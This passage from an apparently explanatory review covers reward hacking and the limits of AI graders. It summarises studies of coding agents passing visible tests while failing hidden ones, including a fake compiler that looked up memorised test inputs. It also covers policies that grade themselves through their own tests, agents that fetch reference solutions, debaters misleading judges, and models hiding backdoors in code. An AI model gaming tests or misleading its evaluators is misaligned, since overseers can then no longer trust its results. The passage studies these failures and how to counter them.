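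A strong grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded answers for the content they included.

Besides success rates, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measured how quickly each side of its oversight games improves as models become more capable. On the Elo scale, an overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

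1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Suppose an overseer and its opponent start level and both gain 400 points of general capability. If this raises the overseer's skill at the game by 400 points and the opponent's by 200, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%. If the gains are reversed, it falls to 24%. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game where one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it, the attackers improved faster, mainly because they got better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them.

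### Gaming tests of code

Tests of code are harder to fool with persuasive wording, but they check only what somebody thought to test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked, while a hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query.

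Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with project size. The gap's 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

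Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures to make the parts work together. Some cases were clearly gaming, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling anything. The experiment didn't train the models, so it shows what agents do when they revise their work against visible tests, not what they would learn from repeated training on those tests.

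Training can lead a policy to game its grader routinely. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the grader accepted test functions that the policy had written itself, and the hacking rate reached 49.8%. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model suppressed the hacking, but mostly by preventing learning, since accuracy stayed within three points of the original model's. Gao and colleagues had also found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early.

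Blocking access to the answers is a more direct remedy. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents retrieved reference solutions during training, so their access to the network and to the project's history was restricted. The trained agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%, though this doesn't show how much the restrictions contributed.

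Some developers now look for loopholes both before and during training. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers used agents to search the training tasks for exploits over several rounds before training, and fixed what they found. During training, they audited the policy's work, and a grader cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, though this figure excludes any exploits the grader missed.

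### Comparing the reward sources

No study has measured how quickly developers can refresh each kind of grader, so the third column of this table is a judgement based on what a refresh involves.

| Reward source | What exploits it | Speed of refresh | Independent evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | persuasive wrong answers, and errors that take too long to find | slow, since people must label new answers | known answers, or experts without a time limit |
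| AI judge | favoured words, fluent mistakes, gaps in the rubric | fast for new instructions, slower for a retrained judge | stronger judges of other kinds, checked against people |
| Programmatic check | untested cases, or access to the tests or answers | fast once somebody has found the loophole | hidden tests and audits of the agent's work |
| Mixture | mistakes that all parts share, or one weak part if scores add up | as fast as its quickest part, such as a new penalty every five updates | a check that no part of the mixture uses |

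If a mixture of checks adds their scores, a policy can make up for failing one check by exploiting another, as with rubric criteria. Requiring an answer to pass every check prevents this, but each extra check may wrongly reject some good answers.

The second grader needs checking too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed with each other on whether an agent had hacked its reward in 93.6% of runs, but each matched human verdicts on only 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared their reference judge's scores with human scores at 24 points in training and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore accurate enough to detect a large drop in quality, but perhaps not a small one.

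### Whether stronger graders keep pace

Several results support the case that graders can keep pace. Stronger judges limited exploitation in experiments by Wang and by Mahmoud and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not exploit a fixed reward model more than smaller ones, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw much the same rise in undeserved credit with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Developers can also use each new model to improve the grader, as Kenton and colleagues did by making the policy its own critic. If the critic gets better at finding mistakes as fast as the solver gets better at hiding them, a weaker judge may be enough.

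But better graders don't fix every cause of failure. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader still gave undeserved credit, and it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric left out. Wen and colleagues' policies became more misleading to their evaluators without becoming more accurate. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps on the same projects, but gaps were wider on larger projects, which developers tend to give to more capable models.

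In most of these experiments, researchers could also check the policy against something better, such as an answer key or much stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues could check a 7-billion-parameter policy against three frontier models, but a company training the next frontier model has no stronger models to use. Kenton and colleagues came closer to that situation by using a judge weaker than the policy, but the difference was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy peaked at about 75%.
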